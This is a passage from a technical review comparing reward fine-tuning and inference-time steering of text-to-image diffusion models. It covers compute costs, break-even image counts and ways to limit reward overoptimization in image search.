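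Tang and colleagues' method drifted further than MIRA when measured with CMMD, a separate distance between sets of images. Its distance from 900 ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.5 images was 0.281, compared with 0.063 for MIRA. In a study, 100 participants preferred MIRA's images in 80.3% of comparisons when the reward was the aesthetic score. The figure was only 55.75% with SDXL as the generator and HPSv2 as the reward, so MIRA's advantage may be small when both are better.

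Another of their tests offers indirect evidence that selection is safer than noise optimization. With the aesthetic score as the reward and GPT-4o as the judge, MIRA beat Tang and colleagues' noise optimization method on 80% of simple animal prompts but beat best-of-50 selection on only 62%.

### Rewards on unfinished images

Methods that score the predicted clean image can favor the wrong sample even when the reward is accurate on finished images. If a prompt asks for three dogs, a blurred prediction of one large dog might score higher than a prediction of three small, indistinct dogs, although the second would have become the better picture.

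Results from Gourabathina and colleagues fit this explanation. They compared three methods on SDXL, all using ImageReward as the reward. Best-of-4 gave objects the right colors on 38% of GenEval's prompts with two colored objects, compared with 24% for Feynman-Kac steering with four particles and 41% for their own method, which scores short previews instead of blurred averages. On the older Stable Diffusion 1.4, however, the three methods differed by only four points.

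The errors may be largest where steering is most useful, on outputs the base model rarely produces. Nguyen, Blondé and Kalousis (2025), in *Stein Diffusion Guidance*, argue that guidance from a single predicted image is especially unreliable for these outputs. They show that this shortcut ignores the mismatch between the predicted images and those the model would actually produce. Their method generates a group of predictions and adjusts them together to reduce the mismatch before computing the guidance.

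Another option is to train the reward model on noisy latents. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) tested such a model on 1,000 pairs from HPDv3, adding fresh noise to each pair ten times. The scores varied much more at high noise levels, but which image scored higher changed only occasionally. This shows that the model's choices are consistent, but not that they are correct.

A steering method can also wait until a score is likely to be informative. For image editing, *Adaptive Inference-Time Scaling via Early-Step Latent Verification for Image Editing* (2026) uses one network to assess whether a latent is clear enough to judge, and a second to assess whether the candidate is worth continuing.

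### Ways to limit the damage

The evidence for local search is mixed. It preserved variety on ImageNet, but on DrawBench both local algorithms got lower grades than random search with every verifier. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models for Infrared Data Generation* (Horstmann, Clouser and Khezeli, 2025) also found random search better. They adapted FLUX.1-dev to infrared images and trained CLIP to distinguish real infrared images from grayscale photographs. FID, which the search didn't optimize, fell from 74.58 to 69.15 with zero-order search and to 66.74 with random search. Each search had only 336 network runs, enough for 12 images, which may be too few for serious reward hacking.

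In Riise and colleagues' experiments, searching with an ensemble of reward functions raised the aesthetic score, CLIPScore and ImageReward together, so an ensemble can improve one score without lowering another. But as with training on several rewards, it doesn't protect against errors that the reward functions share.

There is better evidence for using different scorers for different parts of the search. Zhang and colleagues steered an ImageNet generator towards a requested class by combining gradient guidance with best-of-N. When the same classifier supplied the gradient and chose the final image from eight candidates, a third classifier recognized the requested class in 35.8% of results. This rose to 49.2% when a different classifier chose the final image. Using two classifiers with four candidates worked slightly better than using one with eight. An image that exploits one classifier's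 weaknesses is less likely to be chosen by another.

The simplest remedy is to generate fewer candidates. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm HedgeTune uses a set of outputs with both proxy scores and true quality scores to find the best N. The true scores have to come from people or a much more reliable judge. Khalaf and colleagues also recommend soft best-of-N, which picks a candidate at random with probability proportional to exp(λ r) instead of always taking the one with the highest score. This is useful when N is already too large, but in the three-image example it works less well than reducing N. With 64 candidates, no λ brings the average value to users above 0.2, while ordinary best-of-17 reaches 0.52.

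## What the two approaches cost

Fine-tuning takes a lot of computation before the first image and usually adds none afterwards. Steering usually takes none in advance but adds computation to every image. Both need a reward function first, and collecting labels for it usually costs more than training it, as ImageReward's two months of annotation and PickScore's short training run suggest. The comparisons below leave out that cost because fine-tuning and steering can use the same reward model.

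### The cost of a training run

Reinforcement learning uses computation to generate images, score them and update the weights. In the DiffusionNFT experiments, Zheng and colleagues generated 1,152 images per round, 24 for each of 48 prompts. At 10 denoising steps per image, without guidance, a round takes 11,520 network runs. The model reached 0.98 on GenEval after about 1,000 iterations. If an iteration is one such round, training took about 1.15 million images and 11.5 million network runs, not counting the weight updates.

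Liu and colleagues trained Flow-GRPO on 24 A800 GPUs, so each day of training used 576 GPU-hours. They measured a fourfold speedup from generating training images in 10 steps, but without the KL penalty. The penalty protects against reward hacking but makes training take longer.

DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO by the clock, depending on the reward. On GenEval, Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 iterations to reach its lower score, but that model used classifier-free guidance and DiffusionNFT did not. Zheng and colleagues also started both methods from the same model without guidance:

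| Training reward | Flow-GRPO iterations | Final score | DiffusionNFT iterations | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 4,000 | 0.97 | 1,000 | 0.98 |
| Lettering | 1,000 | 0.96 | 150 | 0.97 |
| PickScore | 4,000 | 23.62 | 2,000 | 24.03 |

Here DiffusionNFT needed between half and about a seventh as many iterations. The choice of algorithm can therefore change the compute needed for fine-tuning severalfold, and any break-even figure depends on that choice.

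A new reward generally requires a new training run. Zheng and colleagues compared their model mainly with three Flow-GRPO models, each trained on a different reward, which took more than 11,000 iterations in total. Their own model learned five rewards in 1,700 iterations, but the saving is smaller than those figures suggest because they generated its training images in 40 steps instead of 10 to improve quality. A new base model also requires retraining, even if the reward stays the same.

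### The cost of each steered image

Singhal and colleagues timed Feynman-Kac steering with ImageReward and 100 denoising steps. The first three columns give seconds on one A100 GPU, and the last gives seconds on two GPUs working in parallel:

| Model | One image | Four images | Four steered particles | Four steered particles, two GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.4 | 7.3 | 8.1 | 5.0 |
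| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 4.6 | 15.6 | 17.4 | 9.1 |
| SDXL | 11.5 | 42.3 | 43.5 | 21.7 |

Nearly all the extra time goes into generating three more images. Decoding, scoring and resampling add only 0.8 to 1.8 seconds to the time best-of-4 would take. A second GPU shortens the wait but doesn't reduce total GPU time, since two GPUs running for 21.7 seconds use as much as one running for 43.4 seconds.

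On a single GPU, the small Stable Diffusion 2.1 takes 17.4 seconds with steering, while SDXL takes 11.5. One of the paper's main claims, that the steered model outperforms SDXL in less time, depends on running the steered model on two GPUs, which reduces its time to 9.1 seconds. The steered model scored higher than SDXL on GenEval and ImageReward but lower on HPSv2.

Gradient guidance takes more compute than particles because it backpropagates during sampling. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, one image with gradient guidance took 20 seconds, more than eight times as long as an ordinary image, and four particles with gradient guidance took 55 seconds. Optimizing the starting noise requires backpropagating through the whole sampler, which Ma and colleagues say takes a prohibitive amount of compute for large models. On ImageNet, they found that optimizing the noise had no significant advantage over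 their gradient-free search.

Their own searches also required many network runs, 1,920 to 3,840 per image on FLUX.1-dev, which is 64 to 128 times the usual number.

Search can still save computation if it makes a smaller model good enough. Ma and colleagues ran the small model PixArt-Σ on DrawBench, using their ensemble of three verifiers to choose the best image. They measured its computation relative to one ordinary FLUX.1-dev image:

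| Model | Relative computation | Aesthetic | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, no search | 1 | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| PixArt-Σ with search | 0.06 | 5.94 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 84.67 |
| PixArt-Σ with search | 0.09 | 6.03 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 85.62 |
| PixArt-Σ with search | 2.59 | 6.20 | 0.73 | 1.15 | 86.95 |

The small model with search matched or beat FLUX.1-dev on every score using about a tenth of the computation, though the computation figures are approximate. The search optimized the first three scores, so only Gemini's grade is an independent check. On ImageNet, a medium-sized model with search beat a larger one without it when the budget was small. Search helped the smallest model less because it started too far behind.

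### When scoring is the expensive part

Leaving the reward model out of the count makes little difference with a small scorer, but accurate scorers tend to be large. Riise and colleagues timed four of them on an H100 GPU:

| Scorer | Time per image (ms) | GPU memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 14 | 1.6 |
| Aesthetic score | 19 | 1.6 |
| ImageReward | 25 | 1.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 500 | 15.3 |

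The image generator, Infinity, took 800 milliseconds per image. Scoring each candidate with LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, added more than 60% to that time. In tests, LLaVA-OneVision was clearly better than ImageReward at judging positions but slightly worse at judging colors, shapes and textures, so the extra time was worthwhile only for some prompts.

The scorer's speed matters even more for methods that score unfinished images. In the comparison of steering methods on SDXL described earlier, Feynman-Kac steering computed 24 scores per returned image and SVDD computed 396. At 25 milliseconds per score, scoring would take 0.6 seconds for Feynman-Kac steering and 10 seconds for SVDD. At 500 milliseconds, it would take 12 seconds and more than three minutes. By comparison, generating four SDXL images takes only about 42 seconds. These estimates combine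 timings from different GPUs and ignore decoding, but the difference is too large for that to matter.

A slow scorer increases the compute needed for fine-tuning too. Scoring the 1.15 million images in the DiffusionNFT example would take 8 GPU-hours with ImageReward and 160 with LLaVA-OneVision, but this scoring is done only once.

In generators that make an image in one step, by contrast, decoding and scoring take most of the time because generation is so fast. *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers* (Bucciarelli, Turri and colleagues, 2026) uses one such generator, SANA-Sprint. A conventional vision-language scorer needs the latent decoded into pixels, and then encodes those pixels with CLIP. The paper's scorer reads the generator's internal activations about a third of the way through its layers, so it needs neither the decoder nor CLIP. The program finishes generating only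 the highest-scoring candidate.

Generating and scoring a candidate took 102 milliseconds on an A100, compared with 277 for the conventional pipeline. That is the 63% saving the paper reports. The saving for a finished image is smaller, because completing the winner takes time too:

| Candidates | Conventional scorer (ms) | Scorer on activations (ms) | Saving (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 554 | 363 | 34 |
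| 4 | 1,108 | 565 | 49 |
| 6 | 1,662 | 767 | 54 |

The conventional approach takes 277 milliseconds per candidate. The new approach takes about 101 milliseconds per candidate plus a fixed 161 milliseconds, so the time saved approaches 63% only when there are many candidates.

The time the new scorer saves can be used to consider more candidate images. With about 550 milliseconds per image, it could choose from four candidates instead of two, and accuracy on GenEval rose from 75.4% to 78.1%. With 1,650 milliseconds, the gain was only half a point. Both scorers were trained on labels from GenEval's own evaluator, so these accuracies probably overstate how well they would do on other prompts.

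Steering with this kind of scorer also requires one-time training. Bucciarelli and colleagues generated about 118,000 images to train theirs, and because it depends on one generator's activations, they had to train another for a second generator, a one-step version of PixArt-α. The second scorer was 48% faster than the conventional one, but given equal time, its GenEval results were within half a point of the conventional scorer's in four of five settings and 0.7 points lower in the other. The value network built from HPSv3 requires similar one-time training.

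### How many images it takes to break even

If fine-tuning and steering gave equally good images, the cheaper choice would depend only on how many images someone needs. The break-even point is

images = GPU-seconds of fine-tuning / extra GPU-seconds per steered image

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, steering with four particles takes 8.1 seconds per image and ordinary sampling takes 2.4, so steering adds 5.7 seconds. If fine-tuning takes 100 GPU-hours, or 360,000 GPU-seconds, the time added by steering exceeds that after about 63,000 images. Making that many images takes more than three years at 50 a day and about an hour and a half at a million a day.

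The training times that Prabhudesai and colleagues measured come to 3.2 GPU-hours for AlignProp and about 92 for DDPO. For Flow-GRPO, the last row below assumes one day of training on 24 GPUs, the number Liu and colleagues used, rather than a measured total.

| Cost of fine-tuning | Four particles (5.7 s extra) | Gradient guidance (17.6 s) | Both (52.6 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 GPU-hours (AlignProp) | 2,000 | 650 | 220 |
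| 92 GPU-hours (DDPO) | 58,000 | 19,000 | 6,300 |
| 100 GPU-hours (round figure) | 63,000 | 20,000 | 6,800 |
| 576 GPU-hours (assumed) | 364,000 | 118,000 | 39,000 |

The last row is the roughest estimate because it combines the compute for training the larger Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the compute for steering Stable Diffusion 1.5. Steering the larger model would probably add more time per image, which would lower the break-even point.

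The table also assumes that all GPU time costs the same, that the first training run succeeds, and that the reward and the base model stay in use long enough. If a team needs ten runs to find good settings, or has to retrain for ten different rewards, every number in the table grows tenfold.

The least realistic assumption is that the two approaches produce images of equal quality. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Singhal and colleagues got a GenEval score of 0.546 with four particles, while a version fine-tuned with DPO scored 0.467 with one image. For users who care about that score, this particular fine-tuned model never becomes the better choice, however many images they make. Flow-GRPO scored 0.95 on a newer model, far above any four-particle result in the experiments described earlier, so steering may not be a substitute for fine-tuning in that case, however much compute it uses.

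The comparison also depends on how many images users want. Bucciarelli and colleagues note that commercial services often return up to four images per prompt. If users want all four, steering adds only 0.8 seconds to the 7.3 that four ordinary images take on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Fine-tuning for 100 GPU-hours would then use less compute than steering only after 450,000 prompts. However, steered particles often descend from the same ancestor, so the four images may be similar.

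We can also compare the two approaches by counting network runs, which don't depend on the GPU. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium takes 40 steps per image, or 80 network runs with guidance, so best-of-4 takes 320. The DiffusionNFT model works without guidance and takes 40, which saves 280 runs per image. Generating its training images took 11.5 million runs, so it breaks even after about 41,000 images. The true break-even point is higher, probably several times higher, because training also runs the network forwards and backwards to update the weights.

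### Training the result of steering into the weights

A team can also steer for a while, train the model on the results, and then stop steering. In the simplest version, which uses best-of-N, the program generates N images for each prompt, keeps the best one and fine-tunes the model on it. If the model learned to imitate the selected images perfectly, a single image from it would be as good on average as the best of N.

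With N = 24, a training set of 10,000 winners requires 240,000 images. Choosing the best of 24 for every user would require 23 extra images each time, so fine-tuning requires fewer images overall after about 10,400 user images. For large N, this break-even point is close to the number of winners needed for training. The weight updates require additional compute, which this calculation leaves out.

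In tests by Liu and colleagues, Flow-GRPO outperformed several methods, including training on the winners. With groups of 24, both methods generate the same number of images per step. The only difference is that training on the winners discards 23 of every 24 images, whereas Flow-GRPO also learns from the bad ones. When Zheng and colleagues trained on positive examples alone, the rewards collapsed instead of rising slowly. Their version weighted every image instead of keeping only the winner, and it ran without guidance, which may explain the different result.

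Better steering could also supply better training data. Singhal and colleagues suggest using Feynman-Kac steering to generate images for preference learning. On SDXL, generating four images this way would take only 1.2 seconds longer (43.5 seconds instead of 42.3). But methods that compare images within a group learn from the differences between them, and steering makes the images more alike.

Adjoint matching does something similar for gradient steering, since it moves the cost of the gradients from each image to the training run.

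The clearest case of this kind involves classifier-free guidance, which is itself a form of steering. Zheng and colleagues regard what DiffusionNFT learns from good and bad images as a comparable push. They trained this push into the generator rather than applying it from a second network during sampling, so each image needs half as many network runs. Even compared with guidance alone, the computation saved equals that used to generate the training images once the model has produced about 288,000 images, again leaving out the weight updates.

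Fine-tuning a model on steered outputs also makes the mistakes of steering permanent. If a team trains on the highest-scoring image from each batch of 24, a rare defect can become at most 24 times as common. If the team then repeats the process with the new model, the defect can become up to 576 times as common as it was originally.
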